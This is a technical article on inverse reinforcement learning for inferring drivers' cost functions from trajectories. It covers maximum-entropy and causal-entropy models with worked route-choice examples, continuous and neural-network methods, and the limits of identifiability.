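# Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Driver Cost Functions from Trajectories

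## Inferring what drivers weigh from how they drive

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer, from a record of someone's behaviour, an objective that would make the behaviour sensible. In driving, the record is a set of trips or manoeuvres, and the objective is a cost function, which gives each way of driving a number, with lower numbers being better. Transport researchers fit cost functions to predict which roads people will take, and engineers of automated vehicles use them to help a car choose how to move.

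A choice between two roads shows the idea. Suppose a driver can get to work in seven minutes by a road with one hard left turn across oncoming traffic, and instead takes a nine-minute road without one. What was the turn worth? If minutes and hard lefts are all that matter to this driver, and the driver picks whichever road costs less, then

$$9\,w_{\text{time}} \le 7\,w_{\text{time}} + w_{\text{left}},$$

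where the two weights are the cost of a minute and the cost of a hard left. So the turn costs at least as much as two minutes of driving. Now suppose roadworks stretch the detour to twelve minutes, and the driver takes the hard left after all. Then the turn costs at most five minutes. Two mornings have put its price between two and five minutes, and mornings with other detours would narrow the range.

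In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis to infer what drivers weigh when choosing routes across the city. Their fitted model assigned a penalty in seconds to each kind of turn and to a mile of each kind of road.

### From cost to behaviour and back

A trajectory is the sequence of a vehicle's positions and speeds or, for route choice, the sequence of road segments it covers. A demonstration is a recorded human trajectory used as an example to learn from. Features are the measured properties of a trajectory that enter the cost, such as minutes and hard lefts in the example above, or the closest gap and the harshest braking in a lane change. In the simplest models, the cost is a weighted sum of the features, so learning the cost means learning the weights. Much of the literature uses rewards instead, which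 are costs with the sign reversed.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each situation. Policies are usually defined within a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of reaching each next state after an action, and a reward or cost at each step. It often also includes a discount factor $\gamma$, a number at or just below one that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next.

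Road networks fit this framework well. Ziebart and colleagues treated each road segment around Pittsburgh as a state and each transition at an intersection as an action, which gave them over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. The destination is a state where costs stop accumulating. Each action has a certain outcome, since a driver who turns right ends up on the road to the right. In a model of motorway driving, the state would instead contain the positions and speeds of the car and nearby vehicles, and the actions would be steering and acceleration. The next state would be uncertain, because the van ahead may brake.

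The forward problem runs from cost to behaviour. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, write the planning of a short trajectory as a minimisation:

$$\text{choose } u_0, \dots, u_{T-1} \text{ to minimise } \; C = c_{\text{end}}(x_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t(x_t, u_t), \quad \text{where } x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the car's state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the control applied at that step, and $f$ describes how the car responds. The total cost $C$ is the sum of the costs $c_t$ for each step and a cost $c_{\text{end}}$ for the final state. Further constraints keep speeds and controls within limits and keep the car out of space that other objects occupy. The solution is the planned trajectory.

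In the inverse problem, the trajectories are known and $C$ is unknown. Most methods estimate $C$ by solving the forward problem repeatedly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the common loop, which adjusts the reward's parameters, finds the best policy under the new reward, and repeats until the process converges. This takes a lot of computation when each pass requires planning across a city.

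### Tuning by hand, copying, and inferring a cost

Setting the weights in a planner's cost function by hand is slow, and improving one behaviour often worsens another. Suppose a car brakes too sharply behind parked vans. If an engineer raises the weight on harsh braking, the car slows gently and early, but it also slows early when a gap opens on a slip road, and misses the merge. Raising the weight on progress fixes the merge but brings back some of the sharp braking. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as their example of a task where it is hard to write down exactly how the different aims should trade off. More than two decades later, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, report that simple rewards can produce unintended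 behaviour, while rewards with many terms are hard to tune and can produce brittle policies.

People can usually drive well without being able to state their weights, so demonstrations are an attractive substitute. The most direct way to use them is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict a human driver's action from the situation, without learning a cost function. Its use in driving began with ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that turned camera images into steering commands. Behaviour cloning is simple and scales, and many recent planners that map sensor data directly to a trajectory still train on some form of imitation.

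Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. At 30 metres per second, a heading error of one degree carries a car about half a metre sideways in a second. The car is now nearer the lane edge than the human drivers usually were, so the policy has few examples to go on and its next action is likely to be worse, which takes the car even further from the recorded driving. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift. One remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which the learned policy drives, an expert labels the situations it got into with the right actions, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. This works well, but it needs an expert to provide the labels, which Rahmani and colleagues note is expensive and hard to scale.

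A cost function helps here because it ranks the options from wherever the car is. A planner with a sensible cost on lane position will steer a drifting car back towards the centre even if no demonstrator ever drifted that far. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish learning "how" an expert solves a task from asking "why" the expert behaves that way.

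The same reasoning applies to new places. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. A learned preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs applies anywhere that has speed limits and stop signs. The example overstates the difference a little, since a cloned policy that receives speed limits as an input could also learn to favour fast roads. But a learned cost also lets a planner look ahead. Because costs add up along a route, the planner can accept a slow street now to reach a fast road later, even if nobody demonstrated that combination.

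The assumption that learned weights carry over to new situations can fail. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights do not depend on the destination, which let them learn one set of weights from trips that ended all over the city. A driver who is late for a flight may well weigh time differently from the same driver on the way to the supermarket. A cost function fitted to light traffic may omit a feature that matters only in heavy traffic. Rahmani and colleagues warn that recovered rewards may not transfer across road layouts or traffic densities.

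### From Kalman's question to simulated highways

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist R. E. Kalman set out to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. This literature now calls a control law a policy and a performance index a cost. Kalman gave a complete analysis for a narrow class of systems, with linear dynamics, a single control variable and quadratic costs. Even for these systems, Kalman looked for a set of costs and did not presume there was only one. NASA-funded researchers soon asked the same question about human operators at manual controls, assuming that a person steering a system is trying to optimise something.

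Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the problem to Markov decision processes. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Two require the whole policy to be known, and the third needs only sampled trajectories. They focused on rewards because, they argued, the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018).

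The set they characterised always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. If both weights in the commuting example are zero, every route costs nothing, so the nine-minute road, the seven-minute road and circling the block are all optimal. The all-zero cost is consistent with every choice the driver could have made, so it is not enough to look for a cost under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

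Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards by adding preferences. They favored rewards that make the demonstrated action beat the next-best action by a wide margin, and that are small, with most values at zero. This rules out the trivial solution of zero reward everywhere, but the preferences come from the analyst, and the driver's behavior provides no evidence for them. Later methods choose among the candidates differently, most influentially by assuming that a trajectory's probability falls exponentially with its cost, but each still needs some assumption from outside the data.

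Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good driving without settling the matter. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w^\top \phi$. For any policy $\pi$, define its feature expectations as the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(x_t, u_t)\right].$$

For a motorway driver, the feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ might record time spent in each lane and time spent close behind other cars. With weight vector $w$, the policy's expected reward is $w^\top \mu(\pi)$. If a learned policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's feature expectations and $w$ has length at most one, the two expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$. This holds for every such $w$, so the guarantee does not require knowing the demonstrator's weights.

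The algorithm works towards such a match:

1. Take any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most one, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
3. Solve the forward problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the collection, and return to step 2. Stop when the margin falls below $\epsilon$.

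At that point some mixture of the collected policies matches the demonstrator closely enough. Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated highway with several driving styles, including a careful one that avoided collisions and a nasty one that deliberately hit other cars. The learned policies reproduced the styles, and the method worked just as well on bad driving as on good.

The guarantee covers performance, but the final weights may differ from the demonstrator's, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledge. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If drivers slow down near schools but no feature records schools, a policy can match the drivers on every listed feature and still speed past a school.

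### Predicting, controlling and explaining

How much these issues matter depends on how the recovered cost will be used. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity choice, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue that what a model learns has to suit the question being asked, and that a model can match observed paths without recovering preferences.

For predicting drivers, the right evidence is accuracy on trips that the model has not seen, and a model can be accurate even when its weights are quite wrong. If every hard left in a town happened to be at an unlit junction, a cost on left turns and a cost on darkness would predict the same routes. A navigation company would have no reason to care which was correct unless the council installed street lamps, after which the two predictions could differ.

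Controlling a car is more demanding in one respect, because a planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost. If the learned cost is mistakenly low for a strange manoeuvre that no human ever tried, the planner may well choose it. Testing the cost on human trajectories does little to reveal such errors, so the planner also has to be tested by letting it drive. But the learned weights don't have to match anyone's real motives, as long as the car drives safely and comfortably with them.

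Explaining what drivers value requires strong evidence because different causes can produce the same choice. Tran and colleagues list six reasons a traveller could avoid a toll road: sensitivity to the price, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion caused by other travellers. A flexible reward model can fit the effects of all six as if they were preferences. To separate them, researchers need interventions, such as a new toll or a closed road, or test data generated from a known cost. The review finds that evidence from interventions is still limited, which is a reason for caution in treating fitted weights as a driver's values.

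Tests of learned driving also differ in whether the car carries out the model's plans. An open-loop test gives the model a recorded situation and measures how far its planned trajectory is from the human's. A closed-loop test executes the plan, in simulation or on a road, and the model plans again from each new situation. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they penalise safe plans that differ from the recording, such as changing lanes two seconds later. They also hide compounding errors, because each new situation comes from the human's drive regardless of the model's previous plan.

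Closed-loop tests expose those errors, but in simulation their realism depends on the surrounding traffic. If the other cars only replay a recording, they won't react when the planner cuts them off, and a collision may be due to the replay as much as the planner.

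## The maximum-entropy model step by step

Suppose a set of drivers makes 100 trips between the same two places, with three routes to choose from:

| Route | Minutes | Hard left turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 55 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 15 |

The assumption that drivers always take the lowest-cost route cannot explain these trips. Route 3 is slower than route 2 and has one more hard left, so a driver who dislikes delay and hard lefts should never take it. All three routes have equal costs only if the weights on minutes and turns are both zero. Ziebart and colleagues instead give every route a probability that falls as its cost rises, so high-cost routes are rare but still possible.

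### From averages to probabilities

Like Abbeel and Ng, they started by matching feature averages. Trips in the table average 11.55 minutes and 0.75 hard lefts. Different splits of trips among the routes can give the same average time. Sending 22.5% of trips along route 1 and the rest along route 2 gives 11.55 minutes, and so does sending 48.3% along route 1 and the rest along route 3. Each of these splits leaves one route empty, though the average time doesn't require it. In a city with millions of possible paths, many distributions can match even a long list of averages.

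Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau),$$

where the sum runs over all paths $\tau$. It is zero when one path has all the probability, and largest when every path is equally likely. Their argument was that any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the features don't supply. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a second justification: if an adversary could pick the true distribution from all those that match the averages, the maximum-entropy choice would keep the expected prediction error (measured by log loss) as low as possible.

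The exponential form follows in a few lines. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a path and $\tilde\phi$ their observed average. We want to maximise $H(P)$ subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau) = \tilde\phi$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. Attach a multiplier $w$ to the averages and $\lambda$ to the total, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 - w^\top\phi(\tau) - \lambda = 0.$$

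Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{-w^\top \phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{-w^\top \phi(\tau')}.$$

The path's cost is $w^\top\phi(\tau)$, and the partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal costs have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7.

The derivation does not assume that drivers have costs. The weights are Lagrange multipliers that enforce the averages, so the model can be read as a summary of the data that assumes as little as possible beyond them. The behavioural interpretation, in which drivers seek low costs and make random mistakes, adds an assumption but leads to the same formula.

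### Fitting the weights

The weights that satisfy the averages are also the ones that make the recorded trips most probable. For $N$ demonstrations, the average log likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log P(\tau_i) = -w^\top\tilde\phi - \log Z(w), \qquad \nabla L(w) = \mathbb{E}_w[\phi] - \tilde\phi.$$

The gradient is the model's expected feature totals minus the observed ones. If the model predicts more hard lefts than drivers made, the cost of a hard left goes up. When the two totals agree, the gradient is zero and fitting stops. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the same likelihood and gradient, with the signs reversed because it works with rewards rather than costs.

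Fitting the weights is a convex problem when costs are linear in the weights and actions have deterministic outcomes. The term $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is linear in $w$, and the Hessian of $\log Z$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the model, which is always positive semidefinite. Any local maximum of the likelihood is therefore a global one, although different weights can fit equally well if two features always rise and fall together.

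With three routes and two weights, the example doesn't need a search. Write $a$ for the cost of a minute and $b$ for the cost of a hard left. $Z$ cancels when we take the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{30}{55} = 2a - 2b = -0.61, \qquad \log\frac{55}{15} = a + b = 1.30.$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.50$ and $b \approx 0.80$, so one hard left is worth about 1.6 minutes. With only 100 trips, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 2.2 minutes.

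The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both keeps a turn equivalent to 1.6 minutes but changes the predicted split to 22, 73 and 5 trips. Larger weights mean more consistent drivers, but the fit cannot show whether those drivers care more or make fewer mistakes.

On a real road network we need the gradient. When the weights are zero, each route has a probability of one third, so the model expects 11.67 minutes and 1 hard left. The observed averages are 11.55 and 0.75, so the gradient is 0.12 for minutes and 0.25 for hard lefts. With a step size of one, the new weights are also 0.12 and 0.25. The predicted split moves from 33 trips each to 31, 41 and 28, and further steps move it towards 30, 55 and 15.

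### Two passes instead of a list of paths

Each gradient step needs expected feature totals over all paths, and there are far too many to list. If a trip has 20 stages with two parallel streets at each, there are over a million paths but only 40 streets. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm does the sum street by street:

1. **Backward pass.** Set $Z = 1$ at the destination. Working back from there, compute $Z(s) = \sum_a e^{-c(s,a)} Z(s')$ at each junction $s$, where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking road $a$ and $s'$ is where it leads.
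2. **Local probabilities.** The probability of taking road $a$ at junction $s$ is $e^{-c(s,a)}Z(s')/Z(s)$.
3. **Forward pass.** Start all the trips at the origin, divide them at each junction according to these probabilities, and add up the use of each road.

Suppose routes 2 and 3 share their first seven minutes and then divide. After the fork, route 2 takes five more minutes, at a cost of 2.5, and route 3 takes six more minutes and includes a hard left turn, at a cost of 3.8. The backward pass gives the fork $Z = e^{-2.5} + e^{-3.8} = 0.104$. At the origin, route 1 contributes $e^{-6.6} = 0.0014$, and the shared road contributes $e^{-3.5} \times 0.104 = 0.0032$. The forward pass then sends about 30 of the 100 trips along route 1 and 70 along the shared road. At the fork, 55 of those 70 take route 2 and 15 take route 3.

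Loops can make the sum over paths infinite, even when every road has a positive cost. If a driver can circle the block in either direction at a cost of 0.5 per lap, each extra lap doubles the number of paths but multiplies each path's weight by only 0.61, so the sum grows without limit. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the sum is always finite at the best-fitting cost weights if the demonstrations all reach their destinations. A fixed limit on path length also keeps it finite.

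### Choosing a whole route or one road at a time

Some earlier IRL models assigned probabilities to actions rather than whole paths. At each junction, the probability of taking a road depended on the cost of the best route that began with it. Ziebart and colleagues gave an example with three paths of equal cost, where paths 1 and 2 begin on the same road and path 3 begins on another. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-level model splits trips equally at the first junction, so path 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The action-level probabilities change on the return trip because the paths branch in different places.

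This effect is called label bias. An action-level model divides probability only among paths that branch off at the same junction, so a path through an area with many branches loses probability. As a result, the lowest-cost route may not be the most probable one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) explain in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that action-level fitting is also non-convex, so a search can stop at a local maximum.

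Giving each path a probability of one third isn't always right either. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a car park they pass, most drivers would probably see two options rather than three. Path-level prediction did slightly better on the held-out Pittsburgh taxi trips, but that result covers only one city's roads and drivers.

The choice of model also changes the fitted weights. Fitting the action-level model to the same 100 trips, with routes 2 and 3 sharing a first road, gives weights of 0.44 per minute and 0.86 per hard left. A hard left therefore counts as much as 2.0 minutes instead of 1.6, although both models reproduce the trip counts exactly.

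### When outcomes are partly luck

The model so far assumes that each action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are random, as they are in traffic, an exact version of the path model would average over every possible combination of them, which is usually too much computation. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its outcomes:

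$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{e^{-w^\top\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t).$$

This formula can give badly wrong predictions. Suppose one road always takes 12 minutes, while another crosses a drawbridge and takes 8 minutes if the bridge is down and 30 if it is up, with equal chances. At a cost of 0.5 per minute, the weight of the first road is $e^{-6} = 0.0025$ and the weight of crossing with the bridge down is $0.5 \times e^{-4} = 0.0092$. The model predicts that 79% of drivers take the drawbridge road and that almost all of them find the bridge down, which is impossible when it is up half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that the formula treats an unlikely outcome as something a driver can choose for a small extra cost, here $\log 2$.

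Fitting the approximate model to data makes the problem worse. If 97% of real drivers avoid the bridge, the model can't reproduce that with any weight on minutes, because it always sends at least 44% across. An analyst might then add a bridge feature and conclude that drivers dislike bridges, when they are only avoiding the bridge's 19-minute average travel time.

Maximum causal entropy fixes the problem by letting each action depend only on what the driver could know at the time. The backward pass becomes

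$$Q(s,a) = -c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

and the probability of an action is $e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$. The average over outcomes now comes before the comparison of actions. In the drawbridge example, the bridge has an expected cost of 9.5 against 6 for the sure road, and the model sends 3% of drivers across.

When outcomes are deterministic, $V$ equals $\log Z$, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) confirms that the causal model and the 2008 model are then identical. The Pittsburgh road model was deterministic, so the correction doesn't affect it. A model of merging needs the correction if the car behind may or may not yield. The causal version is still used, for instance in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), but the uncorrected formula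 also still appears in Gammelli and colleagues' 2026 textbook.

### Trajectories that nobody can list

For a lane change, $Z$ is an integral over continuous controls rather than a sum over a short list of roads. Five seconds of steering and acceleration, recorded ten times a second, give 100 continuous variables to integrate over. The main continuous methods differ in how they approximate this integral.

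Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, look only at trajectories close to the demonstration. They approximate the cost there by a quadratic, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. If $g$ is the slope of the total cost with respect to the $d$ control values and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, both measured at the demonstration, the log likelihood is approximately

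$$-\tfrac{1}{2}g^\top H^{-1}g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term favours costs that place the demonstration near a minimum, and the second favours costs that rise steeply around that minimum. If the cost is $w(v-30)^2$, where $v$ is a single speed in metres per second, the best-fitting weight $w$ is 0.125 for a driver who typically strays 2 m/s from 30 and 0.5 for one who typically strays 1 m/s. The inferred preference for a speed is therefore stronger for drivers who hold it more closely.

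This method does not require solving the forward problem, and it can learn from a driver who takes every bend well on a poorly chosen route. But because it compares the recorded trajectory only with nearby ones, it cannot learn anything about a lane change that the driver decided against from a recording of them staying in lane.

Sampling can cover such alternatives. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaces the integral with a sum over sampled trajectories, which are made by generating feasible paths, smoothing them and adding different speed profiles. Where two cars approach a conflict point, the samples include both yielding and going first. On recordings of cars crossing a roundabout, fitting took 6 minutes, compared with 60 for Levine and Koltun's method. The best trajectories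 were on average 0.21 metres from the human ones, compared with 0.23 for Levine and Koltun's, a small difference given the spread between trips. The gap in likelihood was much larger, but Wu and colleagues calculated it over samples from their own generator, which may favour their method.

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses a fixed set of about 30 candidate trajectories. Each is a smooth five-second curve that ends in the current lane or a neighbouring one, at a speed within 5 m/s of the present speed. A simulator runs each one forward, with the cars behind braking if the gap gets too small, and measures its features. As in the three-route calculation, the probability of a candidate is a softmax, meaning its $e^{-\text{cost}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over the whole set.

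### How the candidates change the weights

A finite set makes fitting easy, but the weights then depend on what is in it. Here are the results for the same 100 trips with different sets of routes:

| Candidate set | Cost per minute | Cost per hard left | One turn, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three routes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Route 2 listed twice | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| An unused fourth route added (9 minutes, 3 hard lefts) | 0.37 | 1.01 | 2.7 |

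Listing route 2 twice gives it two shares of probability. The two copies together still have only 55 trips, so the fit has to make route 2 less attractive, which it does mainly by lowering the cost of turns. Including the unused fourth route raises the cost of turns, because that route is the fastest and the fit has to account for why nobody took it. Each change moves the estimate outside the sampling interval of 1.0 to 2.2 minutes. If the fourth route exists but drivers don't know about it, the extra 1.1 minutes per turn comes from that lack of knowledge rather than from a dislike of turning.

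Near-duplicates are common when a computer generates the candidates. A sampler that produces many gentle trajectories and few harsh ones in effect lists gentle driving several times. Importance sampling can correct for this by dividing each sample's weight by the probability of generating it. Wu and colleagues instead divide the range of feature values into bins and resample so that each bin holds roughly the same number. In free driving, this cut the average distance from the human trajectory from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In interactive driving, the likelihood improved but the distance rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. They didn't report how the fitted weights changed, which matters most to anyone who wants to interpret them.

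The candidates also have to be able to match the drivers. If a recorded trajectory is jerkier than every candidate, no weights can make the averages agree, and without a penalty on large weights the fit would keep increasing the reward for jerk. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem because real drivers made small noisy movements, while the candidate trajectories were smooth. They replaced each human trajectory with a smooth curve that had the same start and end conditions. They also fixed the collision weight at −10 because this gave more accurate predictions than learning it, so the weight doesn't measure how much these drivers feared a crash.

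Even when fitting the original taxi model, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a class of "reasonably good paths" to save time and limit loops.

### A neural network in place of the weighted sum

The likelihood doesn't require a weighted sum of features. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ can produce the cost $C_\theta(\tau)$, and the gradient keeps its form:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta C_\theta(\tau)\big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla_\theta C_\theta(\tau_i).$$

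On a grid of road cells, training compares how often the model's paths and human drivers cross each cell. If the model's paths cross a cell on 40% of trips and human drivers cross it on 10%, the difference of 0.3 raises that cell's cost. Backpropagation then adjusts the network so that the costs of cells with similar inputs rise too. Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced this deep version in 2015, and Huang and colleagues describe its later use to learn cost maps for large-scale vehicle navigation.

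The network can learn combinations that nobody listed as features, such as a kerb that matters only near a bus stop. But the problem is no longer convex, so two training runs can end with different costs. The original argument from matching averages also no longer applies, although Gleave and Toyer say the method still seems to work well in practice. Huang and colleagues kept a linear cost because they wanted weights they could interpret.

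Networks can also help with sampling. In guided cost learning (2016), a driving policy generates trajectories, importance weights correct for how often it produces each kind, and the cost network takes a gradient step. The policy then trains briefly on the new cost, so its samples stay close to the trajectories that matter most. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses Langevin sampling, which repeatedly adjusts a trajectory to lower its cost and adds random noise. It applies this method to driving with both linear and neural-network costs.

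A more flexible cost function doesn't necessarily fit better. In Wu and colleagues' roundabout comparison, guided cost learning was on average 3.7 metres from the human trajectory, compared with 0.21 metres for the linear cost, and its error grew to 47 metres on a road layout it had not seen. But it had only 80 training trajectories and none of the hand-made features that the linear model used, so the result is better evidence about learning from very little data than about neural-network costs in general.

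## What theory says trajectories can and cannot determine

In the three-route example, 100 trips gave a single estimate for the cost of a minute and another for the cost of a hard left. This worked because the routes happened to combine minutes and turns in different ways. It also relied on assumptions about how far ahead drivers look, what they know, and why some of them take a worse route. A cost function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. Extra trips reduce sampling error, but they can't distinguish between two cost functions that predict exactly the same trips.

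### Features that move together

Suppose route 3 closes, and 30 drivers still take route 1 (10 minutes, two hard lefts) for every 55 who take route 2 (12 minutes, none). With $a$ for the cost of a minute and $b$ for the cost of a hard left, the split now gives a single equation:

$$\log\frac{30}{55} = 2a - 2b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b - a = 0.30.$$

Every pair of weights with this difference fits the trips perfectly. A driver who is indifferent to time fits as well as one who pays 0.5 per minute, but they part ways when the council opens a new 20-minute route with no hard lefts:

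| Driver | Cost per minute | Cost per hard left | Route 1 to route 2 | New route to route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to time | 0 | 0.30 | 30 to 55 | 100 to 100 |
| Dislikes delay | 0.50 | 0.80 | 30 to 55 | 2 to 100 |

So the same records support both a forecast that the new road will be as popular as route 2 and one that it will be almost empty.

A choice depends only on how the available options differ, so an analyst needs as many independent differences in features as there are weights. If every route across a river uses the same toll bridge, the analyst cannot learn how much drivers mind the toll, however many crossings are recorded. Similarly, a motorway driver who closes up on the car ahead usually saves time but loses safety margin. Different combinations of those two weights can then explain the same behaviour, unless the recordings include drivers who could save time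 without closing up, for example by using an empty lane.

### Costs that slide along a route

Even with varied routes, an analyst who estimates a separate cost for every road faces another ambiguity, called potential shaping. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $h(s)$, its potential, and add $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a trip of $T$ steps, the additions sum to

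$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T h(s_T) - h(s_0).$$

The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Without discounting, the remaining terms are the same for all routes between the same two places, so behaviour does not change. With discounting, the last term shrinks on longer trips, so the potential of the destination must also be zero for behaviour to stay the same.

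Costs work the same way. In the earlier example, routes 2 and 3 share a road costing 3.5 up to a fork, then take separate roads costing 2.5 and 3.8. Giving the fork a potential of 2 raises the cost of the shared road to 5.5 and lowers the costs of the separate roads to 0.5 and 1.8, but the routes still cost 6.0 and 7.3 in total. Someone reading the new costs road by road would conclude that drivers strongly dislike the shared road and hardly mind the separate ones.

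This could mislead a planner. Suppose the council builds a second, eight-minute road to the fork, and the analyst assigns it a cost of 0.5 per minute, or 4.0 in total. Under the original costs, 62% of drivers heading for the fork would stay on the old seven-minute road, but under the shifted costs only 18% would. Data on trips to other destinations can't reveal the error, because the potential changes the cost of every route between the same two endpoints by the same amount.

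In traffic, shaping can turn a dislike of consequences into a dislike of actions. Suppose a driver on a slip road can push into a gap or wait, and waiting has a cost of 4. Pushing in has a cost of 0 if the car behind yields and 10 if it doesn't, because both cars then brake hard. In a town where 90% of drivers yield, pushing in has an average cost of 1, so the causal model predicts that the driver pushes in 95% of the time. Another driver doesn't mind hard braking but dislikes pushing in, at a cost of 1, and so also pushes in 95% of the time. If both drivers move to a city where only half of drivers yield, the first driver's average cost of pushing in rises to 5 and that driver pushes in 27% of the time, while the second still does so 95% of the time.

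Cao and colleagues proved that this is the general situation for one policy in one environment. Their first theorem assumes a finite set of states and actions and a driver who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. It also assumes that the analyst knows the policy $\pi$ exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the amount of randomness $\lambda$. Even then, for any function $v$ over states, the reward

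$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy, and every reward that produces it has this form. The observed behaviour determines the first term and says nothing about $v$, which is the value that the driver expects from each state onwards. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ unknown rewards but only $n(k-1)$ independent choice probabilities, which leaves $n$ rewards' worth of freedom.

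In the extreme case where $v$ is zero, if 70% of drivers turn right at a junction and the rest turn left, the reward is $\log 0.7$ for turning right and $\log 0.3$ for turning left. These rewards fit the data perfectly, but they only restate the drivers' choices. If roadworks block the right-hand road further along, the model still predicts that 70% of drivers will turn right.

### What varied places and drivers add

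The slip-road example also shows a way out. Let $B$ be the cost of hard braking and $D$ the cost of waiting minus any direct cost of pushing in. The log odds of pushing in are 3 in the town and −1 in the city, so

$$D - 0.1B = 3, \qquad D - 0.5B = -1.$$

The solution is $B = 10$ and $D = 4$, which are the first driver's true costs. More generally, Cao and colleagues' second theorem shows that if two people have the same reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

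The environments have to differ enough to keep small errors from distorting the estimate. If hard braking followed 10% of attempts in one town and 12% in another, an error of 0.1 in the difference between their log odds would change the estimate of $B$ by 5. The calculation also assumes that drivers in both places have the same costs. If city drivers mind waiting less, the calculation will misattribute that difference to braking.

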